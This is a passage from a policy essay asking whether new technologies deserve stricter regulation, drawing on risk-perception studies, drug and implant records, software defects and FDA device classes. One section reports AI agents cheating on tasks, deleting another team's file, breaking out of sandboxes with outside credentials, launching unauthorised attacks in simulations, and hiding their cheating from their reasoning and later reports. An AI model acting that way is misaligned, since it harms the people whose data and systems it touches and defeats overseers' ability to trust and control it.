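Ending the extra duties on a fixed date would reward a developer for collecting no data and waiting. Time should therefore count toward that date only while the developer supplies the evidence the regulator requested at the start. For harms that appear immediately, the requirement could instead be a number of monitored uses, which the regulator could set with the rule of three. For harms that take years to appear, the regulator could lift the other duties and keep only the monitoring. A later change to the system, or several small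 changes that add up, could then trigger a new review of whatever the old evidence no longer covers.

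## Whether people overrate the risks of new technology

Many people who complain about a bias against novelty assume that the public overrates the risks of new technology, although Huber's political explanation of strict rules does not depend on this. The assumption combines three claims: people notice that a technology is new, its newness makes it seem more dangerous, and they are wrong to think it more dangerous. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people could notice novelty without fearing it, or fear it for good reason.

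### Nine ratings and two factors

Much of the evidence comes from the psychometric paradigm, a line of research in which people rate hazards on numerical scales. In its founding 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others against it, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20.

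Everyone also rated the 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, a replication of the study, list them:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the harm comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far a person can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
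- how much people dread it
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rise and fall together, and factor analysis finds such patterns. Suppose a school has its pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, French and German. If pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in geometry, and those who do well in French usually do well in German, two summary scores (one for maths, one for languages) keep most of the information in the four marks. Factor analysis calculates summary scores like these, called factors. A scale's "loading" on a factor is the correlation between the two, so a loading near 1 means that they rise and fall almost together, and one near −1 means that one falls as the other rises. Researchers name each factor afterwards by looking at which scales load most heavily on it.

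The 1978 ratings produced two factors, now usually called unknown risk and dread risk. Newness had a loading of 0.87 in absolute value on unknown risk, but only 0.14 on dread risk. People clearly noticed which technologies were new, and the ones they rated as new were mostly the ones they thought users and scientists understood least.

But newness had almost no correlation with how risky the technologies seemed (0.05), while dread's correlation was 0.64. With only 30 items, the result for newness is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The study therefore can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction, but it doesn't support the idea that novelty frightens people.

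Slovic and colleagues reached a similar result in *Rating the Risks*, which compared League members, students, members of a business and professional club, and risk experts. Without using newness, they could predict the risk judgments of the League members and students almost perfectly from dread, the chance that an accident would be fatal, and the participants' own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. In his review *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic added that the higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the more people want strict regulation to reduce it. If the public wants strict rules for AI, dread is therefore a more likely explanation than novelty.

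### A replication that points both ways

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, 33 of whom judged risk. The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had hardly changed in 35 years; the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.83.

They then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each scale while holding the other eight constant. Each additional point of newness on the seven-point scale went with 14.4 more points of perceived risk, a large effect given that average risk scores ran from 17 to 77. But when they used the two factors instead of the nine scales, technologies higher on unknown risk had *lower* perceived risk, even though newness is one of the main scales in that factor.

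Both results can be true because the regression on nine scales compares technologies that differ in newness but are otherwise alike, while the unknown-risk factor combines newness with how poorly users understand the risk and several other characteristics. Real technologies rarely differ only in newness, because users usually understand the risks of newer ones less well. In these data, each point of poorer understanding among users went with 17.3 fewer points of perceived risk. If a technology were one point newer and one point less well understood by its users, its perceived risk would therefore change by 14.4 − 17.3 = −2.9 points.

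In the published ratings, for example, participants gave food colouring a risk score of 17 and handguns a score of 77.

| How food colouring differs from handguns | Effect on perceived risk |
|---|---:|
| 1.7 points newer | +24 |
| 3.3 points less understood by people exposed | −56 |
| 2.9 points less likely to be fatal | −22 |
| Differences on the six other scales | −7 |
| **Difference the regression predicts** | **−61** |
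| **Actual difference** | **−60** |

According to the regression, food colouring would have seemed even safer if it had been as old as handguns. But the other differences between the two were much larger, so nobody would guess from the risk scores alone that newness had made food colouring seem more dangerous.

### Why the figure of 14.4 is fragile

The regression estimates ten numbers (nine effects and a baseline) from 30 technologies, and the scales overlap heavily. The correlation between newness and poor understanding among users was 0.86 in 2013, so very few technologies were new but well understood, or old but poorly understood. Those few largely determine how the regression divides the effect between the two scales. This overlap alone multiplies the margin of error on newness by 1/√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 1.96, and overlap with the other scales can only widen it.

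A single item can also change the correlation between a technology's age and its perceived risk. In the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published, that correlation, with nothing held constant, is about 0.28, so *older* technologies seemed slightly riskier. Without nuclear power, it rises to about 0.48. Participants saw nuclear power as the newest of the 30 items, and it had the second-highest risk score. The six next newest were food colouring, pesticides, food preservatives, vaccinations, antibiotics and contraceptives. Their average risk score was 20, compared with 35 for the whole list.

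Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because the comparison is between technologies. In a review published in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022), Toby Wise warned that a planned repeat of the 1978 study with 14 items could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.68 or more, however many people took part. A longer list of items would help much more. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024) introduces a data set on 1,004 sources of risk, which should include many more technologies that are new but well understood.

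### Averages and individual people

The two factors, unknown risk and dread risk, describe average ratings, which can show a clearer pattern than any one person's ratings. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested this with 382 participants and 24 activities, nine of which they added to cover current concerns such as global warming and fake news. Both factors appeared again in the averages, but the individual data gave them only "modest" support. The more prominent pattern among individuals was a very strong inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, in which people who thought an activity useful also tended to think it safe.

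An average can group newness with poor understanding even if many individuals don't connect the two, which matters for claims about what "the public" fears. Newness may also not belong reliably to the unknown-risk factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that two of its nine scales consistently loaded on that factor, and newness was not one of them. Those two scales measured how little the public knows about a risk and how little scientists know about it.

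People may also resist an unfamiliar product because they see little use for it, without thinking it especially dangerous. In *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, 973 people rated a selection of 54 consumer products. Familiarity grouped with usefulness and frequent use, while worry and the severity of injuries formed a separate factor.

### A preference for what already exists

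Experiments can isolate the effect of a technology's age, which surveys can't, by describing the same thing as old to some people and as new to others. The psychologist Scott Eidelman and colleagues did this in experiments published in 2009 and 2010 on existence bias, a tendency to think something good simply because it exists. It is related to status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the current option when a change would be just as good or better.

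In one experiment, students preferred an existing university requirement to an alternative, and preferred it more strongly when the researchers said it had been in place longer. In another, people thought better of acupuncture the older the researchers said it was. The same thing happened with a painting and with a piece of chocolate that participants tasted.

The participants may have been reasoning sensibly about acupuncture, since people have at least had time to discover the faults of a practice that has lasted for centuries. That explanation works poorly for the chocolate, because people who have just tasted it don't need to know its history to decide whether they like it. These experiments are the best evidence that age by itself can sway people's judgment.

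These experiments measured approval, though, not perceived danger, so they don't show that people overestimate the likelihood or severity of harm from new technology. A bank manager biased toward older technology might prefer a fifteen-year-old loan formula to a new language model while believing that both make equally many mistakes. That bias could still lead to stricter rules for new systems, because a legislator may demand more of a product that feels less legitimate.

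### Experts who see new risks

The closest test of how novelty affects perceived risk comes from nanotechnology, which uses materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues surveyed 404 American and Canadian specialists in 2010 for *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014). They asked separately whether the benefits and properties of nanomaterials were new and whether the risks were new.

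Specialists who considered nanotechnology's risks new and uncertain also tended to judge it riskier (a correlation of 0.39). This correlation is a little circular, since anyone who believes that a material brings new kinds of risk has already found some risk in it. Whether specialists considered the benefits and properties new was almost unrelated to how risky they judged nanotechnology (−0.01), so it was possible to regard a material as new without regarding it as dangerous.

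Perceptions also varied with people's jobs. Of the scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials, 81% thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 66% of those who study nanomaterial safety and 58% of government regulators and scientists. Regulators were also about twice as likely as developers to answer "don't know" (23% against 11%). All of them knew the field, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the more cautious answers. The regulators may have been more cautious because their job is to think about harm, or the developers more confident because they have a stake in the technology.

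### What people think of AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) is the largest psychometric comparison of public and expert views on AI. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

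| Rating | Public | AI experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than the experts did. In judging AI's overall value, the public gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks, while the experts gave benefits more than three times as much weight as risks.

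The gap in perceived risk between experts and the public does not show that people fear the unfamiliar, because Brauner and colleagues did not ask how new anything seemed, and the groups differed in many other ways. The median age was 36.5 among experts and 51 among the public, and nearly four in five experts were men. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts, publications and conferences, and people who have chosen a career in AI probably thought well of it beforehand. The experts' ratings also cannot serve as the correct answer, because the scenarios concern the next ten years.

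*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), using the same German public sample, found that perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the differences in value between the 71 scenarios. That leaves little room for novelty to affect people's overall judgment directly, but it could still do so indirectly by making a scenario seem riskier or less useful.

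Research on how familiarity with AI relates to perceived risk is inconsistent. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI more risky.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI before and after an event at Harvard University. Their estimates rose by 6 percentage points on average. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate, compared with 22% of the 32 who knew it well. The two groups' estimates had been similar before the event, so the less informed people did not start out more fearful, but they were more easily swayed. The sample was small, and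 people who choose to attend such an event may not react as others would.

Dong and Conway found that attitudes to AI in a job depended on how far the traits that people thought the job required matched the traits they thought AI could have. Their study covered six occupations, including doctors, judges and religious workers, and 500 people in each of 20 countries. AI judges and AI journalists are both fairly new ideas, so novelty could hardly explain why someone accepts one and rejects the other.

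Two surveys asked about predictability and familiarity, which are related to novelty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how predictable AI's consequences are for society, whether AI is a risk, and whether it needs regulation. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) asked people how familiar they were with several forms of AI and whether automated decisions in healthcare are risky. Neither quality is the same as newness, because an old technology such as the stock market can be unpredictable, and people can become familiar with a new chatbot within weeks. None of these studies therefore directly tests whether novelty itself makes AI seem riskier.

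### Accidents as signals

Even if people react more strongly to new technology, the reaction may be reasonable. Slovic defended it in *Perception of risk*. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families affected, because people understand trains and learn little from the crash about future ones. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause enormous alarm because it may be a warning of worse accidents to come. Slovic called this warning the accident's signal value.

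The earlier example shows that the argument is statistically sound. A little-known system with one harm in 100 uses and a better-known one with ten harms in 1,000 both have an estimated harm rate of 1%. If the next use of each system causes harm, the estimate rises to 2 in 101, or about 2%, for the little-known system, but only to 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%, for the better-known one.

Harmless uses should also change the estimate more for the little-known system. After 100 of them, the estimate would fall to 0.5% for that system but only to about 0.9% for the better-known one. The public would be making a mistake if it became alarmed after every accident in a new system but was not reassured by its harmless uses.

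Slovic's argument about signal value supports reacting quickly once something goes wrong in a new system, for example by reviewing it after the first serious incident. It does not support considering the system more dangerous from the start and placing it in a higher risk tier, because the two systems had the same estimated risk before the accident.

The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. They argue that risk estimates based only on deaths and damage leave out such effects, and that public reaction partly corrects for this. The argument is only partly convincing.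 Lost confidence in an industry is a real harm, but much of it came from the alarm itself, so it can't show that the alarm was justified.

### Is the extra worry a mistake?

A researcher needs a better estimate for comparison before calling a perceived risk too high. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and colleagues used annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk judgments followed these numbers closely, while the lay groups' judgments did so only moderately.

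The largest disagreement was over nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year turned out to be disastrous. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against one that bad in a year. Some respondents probably overestimated the danger, but the count of prompt deaths excludes people who die of cancer years later, and the official figure was a calculation about an event that had never happened. Nuclear power also scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, including dread, so even a clear overestimate would not show that people overestimated the danger because the technology was new.

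People's risk ratings for old and new technologies can also differ because they underrate the old risks. Kasperson and colleagues mention that the public took little interest in radon in homes, smoking and driving without seat belts, though the deaths from all three were well documented. If people are too relaxed about old hazards and roughly right about new ones, their ratings will look biased against novelty. The remedy would then be stricter rules for the old hazards, and easing the rules for new ones would make the error worse.

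People may also mean something different by "risk". The 2013 instructions told participants to consider the risk of dying, but most AI surveys leave the word undefined. Someone who calls an AI system risky may be objecting that nobody asked for their consent, or that they would have no way to appeal. Those objections can be valid even if the person greatly overestimates the number of victims.

An experiment could test the bias. Researchers would describe one of the bank's loan scorers to two groups of people, giving both groups the same error rate and number of monitored decisions. They would tell one group that the bank had used the scorer for fifteen years and the other that the bank had finished building it last month. If the second group predicted more wrongful refusals in the next million decisions, the scorer's newness would be affecting their estimates beyond the evidence about errors.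 Some of that effect might be reasonable, because fifteen years cover recessions and other conditions that a month does not. A second version could therefore tell both groups that the scorer had been tested on loans from the same good and bad years.

Without results like these, the claim that people overrate the risks of new technology remains unproven, and legislators have no sound basis for discounting public concern about AI by any particular amount. They can compare perceived risks with records of harm where good records exist, but the newest systems may have too few records to show who is wrong.

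## Whether new technologies cause more harm than old ones

Drug regulators, surgeons and software companies have recorded what happened after new products were introduced. These records can help show whether new technology does more harm than old technology if the products compared do the same job and get the same amount of use. The two battery failures on the Boeing 787, for example, showed that a new component could be dangerous. But to find out whether new aircraft are more dangerous in general, someone would have to compare accidents per flight for designs in their first years of service and older designs on similar routes.

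A fair comparison also has to account for hazards that assessors already know about. Suppose the newest kitchen knives injure more people because they are sharper. A regulator can measure sharpness without knowing how old a design is. Newness helps predict injuries only if new knives cause more of them than equally sharp old ones.

### Why the records can mislead

People often watch new products more closely than old ones. Suppose a new drug and an old one each seriously harm 10 in every 10,000 patients. If doctors report six of those ten cases for the new drug but only two for the old one, the new drug will look three times as dangerous.

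Old products can also seem safer than new ones because the worst of them are no longer sold. Suppose every generation of hip implants has ten equally popular designs, of which three fail in 10% of patients and seven fail in 5%. The average failure rate at launch is 6.5%. If hospitals drop the three poor designs within ten years, the remaining ones average 5%. The next generation will then have a failure rate 30% higher than that of the old designs still in use, although both generations were equally safe when they were new.

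Extra reporting makes a difference in risk appear where there is none. Withdrawals create a real difference for a patient choosing today, because an untried design carries a 6.5% risk on average and a surviving one carries 5%. A regulator would be right to use the higher figure until it has data on the particular design, but should not then add more risk for novelty, because that figure already accounts for it.

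New products can also look too safe, because slow harms have not had time to appear.

### New drugs

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32% of them had a safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

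Trials before approval are often too small and too short to find these problems. According to the medical news site The Hospitalist, most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean up to 3,000 cases if a million people took the drug.

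The study shows that regulators keep learning about a drug's harms after approval, but it had no comparison group of old drugs, so it doesn't show that new drugs are more harmful than the ones they replace. The results also varied widely, even though all the drugs were new. The reporter Fricker gives figures of 60% for psychiatric drugs and 21.4% for drugs against cancer and blood diseases, so what a drug treats was a useful predictor.

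The rate depends heavily on what researchers count as a safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a newer study, covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Downing and colleagues found a much lower rate, but they did not count additions to the ordinary "warnings and precautions" on drug labels, which 33 of the 52 drugs received. At most 12 of the drugs (23%) had a boxed warning, a safety communication or a withdrawal.

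*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested on rodents, cites an earlier study in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. A one-year provisional tier for new drugs would therefore have ended before most of the warnings were issued.

Longer monitoring could show whether new drugs are worse than older ones only if it included both. South Korea requires companies to study some drugs after approval, but *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* found that none of the studies it covered had a comparison group. The studies could show whether side effects matched those in earlier trials, but not whether patients would have done better on an older drug.

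### New hip and knee implants

Australia's joint registry allows a closer comparison because it records how long each type of implant lasts. In *What is the benefit of introducing new hip and knee prostheses?*, Anand, Graves and colleagues (2011) used the registry to study implants that reached the Australian market between 2003 and 2007. They left out most of these because surgeons had used them fewer than 100 times. They compared each remaining implant's results with the combined results of the three best established implants that had at least five years of follow-up. The main measure was revision, a second operation to correct or replace the implant.

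| | New implants studied | Significantly more revisions than the established ones | Fewer revisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hips | 33 | 9 (27%) | 0 |
| Knees | 28 | 8 (29%) | 0 |

Chance cannot explain this, because with 61 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, only one or two new implants should look worse by luck. Closer reporting of problems with new implants is also an unlikely explanation, since a second operation is hard to overlook whether the implant design is new or old.

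The choice of comparison group matters more. Anand and colleagues compared the new implants with the best three established ones, and an average established implant might have failed the same test. Their comparison suits a surgeon who could use one of those three. Showing that new implants were worse than old ones in general would require comparing them with every established implant, including those surgeons had abandoned.

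The absence of better implants is also weaker evidence against new implants if Anand and colleagues counted only statistically significant improvements. Suppose 3% of the established implants needed revision over the same period. An equally good new implant would have about a 5% chance of needing no revisions in its first 100 uses, so it would be hard to show that even a perfect implant was better that early, and much easier to show that a bad one was worse.

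Surgeons may also have had less practice with the new designs. If so, some of the extra revisions came from inexperience and should become rarer over time. Novelty would still have caused that harm, but training would be a better remedy than a permanently stricter tier.

Joint replacement results in Australia improved even as new implants kept arriving. According to the Australian Orthopaedic Association's *Hip, knee and shoulder replacements at all-time high* (2017), revisions as a share of hip operations fell by 31% between 2003 and 2016. The number of implants with unexpectedly high revision rates peaked at 18 in 2011 and then declined. Hips with crosslinked polyethylene, a newer plastic that wears more slowly, needed fewer revisions, although in knees the benefit depended on the implant.

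### Recently changed software

Researchers can compare new and old code within one software product. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) measured how much of Windows Server 2003's roughly 45 million lines of code had changed by the release of its first service pack, a bundle of updates. They compared these changes with the defects in each of the product's 2,465 binaries, the compiled files that make up the program.

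The share of a binary's lines that programmers had added or changed correlated at 0.88 with its defects per thousand lines. Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, explained only about 5% of the differences in defect density between binaries. The result depends on measuring change relative to the existing code, because a thousand changed lines could be most of a small binary or a trivial part of a large one.

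All of these parts shipped together in one product, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But programmers often change code because it is already faulty, and service packs contain many repairs, so some of the correlation may come from old problems that prompted the changes. Nagappan and Ball also used the ratio of changed to deleted lines as a sign of new features. Its correlation with defects was only 0.29, which made adding something new a much weaker predictor of defects than heavily reworking existing code.

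Other characteristics of code predict failure too. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) found that in five Microsoft systems, more complex code was more likely to fail, although no single set of complexity measures worked best for all five. New code might have more defects just because it is more complex.

Research that Nagappan and Ball review suggests that this is only part of the explanation. A system's change history generally predicted faults better than characteristics of the code itself did, and the most successful model in one study gave the most weight to large, recent changes. This is some of the best evidence that newness adds information about risk beyond known hazards, though it supports reviewing systems after major changes more directly than placing every new product in a higher tier. If the bank rewrote half the code around its old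 loan formula last month, the fifteen-year record would be a poor guide to defects in the new code.

### AI models from one generation to the next

AI developers replace their models so often that testers can run the same test on several generations. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. Each model faces 25 such scenarios, with five attempts at each variant.

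OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The models come from different companies, so their ages may have little to do with the gap. Comparing models from the same company is more informative.

Anthropic has also compared its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment that an agent is supposed to stay inside. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

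By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks, Anthropic | Opus 5: 14.1% | Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Cheating on tasks, Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5% |
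| Crossing a sandbox boundary, Anthropic | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Unauthorised attacks in simulations, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: lower rates | GPT-6 Astra: higher rate |

Models of the same age can behave very differently. Gray Swan dates GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon one day apart, yet Neon cheated ten times as often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt cheating more or less often in its cybersecurity tests, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. A regulator would learn more from a model's test results than from its release date.

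A new model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A regulator could reasonably expect a new model to be safer on one hazard and still ask for more evidence on another.

Developers use the record of earlier models when they assess new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with the company's previous models, that a severe, hidden tendency to act against human intentions is unlikely in the models it covers. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

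### What safety tests leave out

A test measures how often a model fails in scenarios that the testers chose. Harm in ordinary use also depends on how many tasks people give the model and how serious a failure would be. Opus 5's cheating rate in Gray Swan's test was about 3.4 times that of Opus 5.5. If the same rates held in ordinary use and people gave Opus 5.5 four times as many tasks, it would cheat more times in total than Opus 5. If they also trusted it with more important work, each case could do more damage.

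The rates are uncertain because the tests are small. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%. Counts of cheating also depend on the tool used to detect it. The US standards institute NIST warns that its figures count only what its current tool detected and are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour. AISI likewise treats its counts as lower bounds.

The tested system may differ from the one people use. AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity filters to see what the model would attempt without them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Although the two are equally new, a malicious user could probably do less harm with Fable.

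Lower rates of misbehaviour may also be less reassuring than they look, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it afterwards.

### More harm from familiar capabilities

A model that misbehaves less can still help people do more harm. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, completed all 12 attempts at AISI's hardest simulated attack on a corporate network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

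Those results show models doing something their predecessors could not. AI can also increase the potential for harm by making a familiar task cheaper or faster. Security experts, for example, have long searched software for flaws. Anthropic's Mythos models helped find 271 of them in the Firefox browser, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026).

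People already knew how to find such flaws, so a regulator looking only for new kinds of capability might have found nothing to review. OpenAI's "net new" criterion would work better here because it also covers scale and cost.

The flaws AI found in Firefox were already there, so closer inspection made an old product look worse. Some had gone unnoticed through two decades of use, which means that long use had not shown the code was safe.

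Finding a flaw makes software safer if its maintainers fix the flaw before an attacker uses it. Until they do, an old program becomes more dangerous as attackers get better tools, and a risk tier based on the program's age would not reflect that.

### What incident databases can distinguish

Collections of AI incidents might seem the best place to look for harm in ordinary use. But the number of reports depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes an incident and how many incidents people report. In an invented example, reports triple for two quite different reasons:

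| | Year 1 | Year 2, with wider use | Year 2, with a new capability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per 10,000 uses | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Share of incidents reported | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Reports | 100 | 300 | 300 |

A database that contains only the reports cannot show whether the system is being used more widely with no more danger per use, or has a new capability that makes each use three times as dangerous.

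*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a page from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated about 41% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, and labeled 17% as "destructive actions". These labels can show what kinds of trouble users complain about, but nobody has verified the reports. The labels also don't show whether an older model could have done the same thing or how many uses passed without trouble.

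Some collections also mix incidents from ordinary use with incidents from testing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, includes 18 incidents from METR's own capability tests. A rise in these incidents could just mean that METR had run more tests.

Individual cases can be hard to classify even when the details are public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents may have had a new ability to coordinate, or an existing ability may have become dangerous once so many of them were running together.

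Investigators could test these explanations by recreating the incident in a secure simulation. They would first substitute an older model, keeping the number of agents and their tools the same. If the older agents failed to carry out the attack, the newer model had probably gained a relevant capability. If they succeeded, investigators could reduce the number of agents until the attack stopped working, which would show how much of the danger came from scale. To let others repeat the incident, a database would need to record the model version, the tools, the number of agents and the cost of running them. It would also need figures on total use to calculate a rate of harm from its reports.

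## Medical devices: placing every new type in the highest class

American law puts every new type of medical device in its strictest class, however harmless the device is, until the FDA decides otherwise. The rule dates from 1976, so regulators have half a century of experience with a risk tier that depends on novelty alone.

### Three classes and a comparison

The law has three classes, which Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, illustrate with familiar products:

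| Class | Risk | Examples | Usual requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Tongue depressors | No formal testing |
| II | Moderate | Powered wheelchairs, nails for broken shinbones | Show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale |
| III | High | Implantable pacemakers | Prove safety and effectiveness, with a clinical trial |

The class II comparison is called a 510(k), after a section of the law. The company names a predicate device, one already lawfully on sale, and shows that its own device has the same intended use. The technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, report that about 99% of the more than 155,000 devices authorised since 1976 took this route. Many needed only laboratory tests.

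The first predicates were the devices already on sale when the law took effect on 28 May 1976. Congress let them stay on the market and made them the standard for later devices, a clear example of Huber's division between old and new.

A device of a new type has no predicate, so section 513(f)(1) of the law puts it in class III without the FDA having to examine it first. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) states that this happens "regardless of the level of risk".

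The FDA's ordinary test for class III is much narrower. According to the FDA (2021), a device belongs there if there is too little information to show that milder rules would be enough, and the device also supports life, matters greatly for preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk. The automatic rule drops both conditions, so a wholly new type of tongue depressor would start in the same class as a pacemaker.

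In lending, a rule like this would put the bank's two scorers in different tiers. The language model raises questions that the formula doesn't, so the regulator would probably find no predicate for it and would start it in the top tier, even though the two have the same estimated error rate.

### Building a way out

For the first two decades, a company with a harmless new device had few options. It could describe the device as an existing type, hope that the FDA would reclassify the new type, or go through full premarket approval, which Congress had designed for dangerous devices.

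Congress added a way out in 1997, now called the De Novo route because the FDA assesses the device afresh. It took several more changes to make the route practical:

- **1997:** A company could ask for class I or II, but only after it had submitted a 510(k) comparison and failed. It then had 30 days to make the request.
- **2012:** Congress let companies apply directly if they could find no predicate.
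- **2016:** Congress removed the 30-day limit for companies that had failed a comparison.
- **2021:** The FDA issued a regulation that specified what a request must contain and let the agency turn away incomplete ones.

The original procedure made companies prepare an application they expected to fail. Aboy and colleagues found that the route produced about ten or fewer classifications a year before 2012, and more than 20 in every year from 2013 to 2022. Since 2017, 97% of these classifications have come from direct requests.

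To get a new type of device into a lower class, a company has to show that specific safeguards deal with its risks. In 2019, the FDA placed a new type of wound suction pump in class II. The agency's order, *Classification of the Negative Pressure Wound Therapy Device* (2021), pairs each hazard with the evidence required to address it. Sterility and shelf-life tests address the risk of infection, and clinical data and tests with intended users address the risk of misuse. These requirements, known as special controls, also apply to every later pump of the same type.

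Automatic class III differs from a provisional tier in which a product is in general use while regulators watch it. A class III device generally can't be sold without premarket approval, so the company can't use experience from ordinary sales to argue for a lower class. It has to rely on studies or on any experience from other countries.

### A heart monitor on a watch

Apple's ECG app records the heart's electrical activity from a watch, and an algorithm checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Electrocardiograms were an old technology, but all the possible predicates were for prescription use, and Apple wanted to sell directly to consumers. Because its intended users were different, the app had no predicate and fell into class III.

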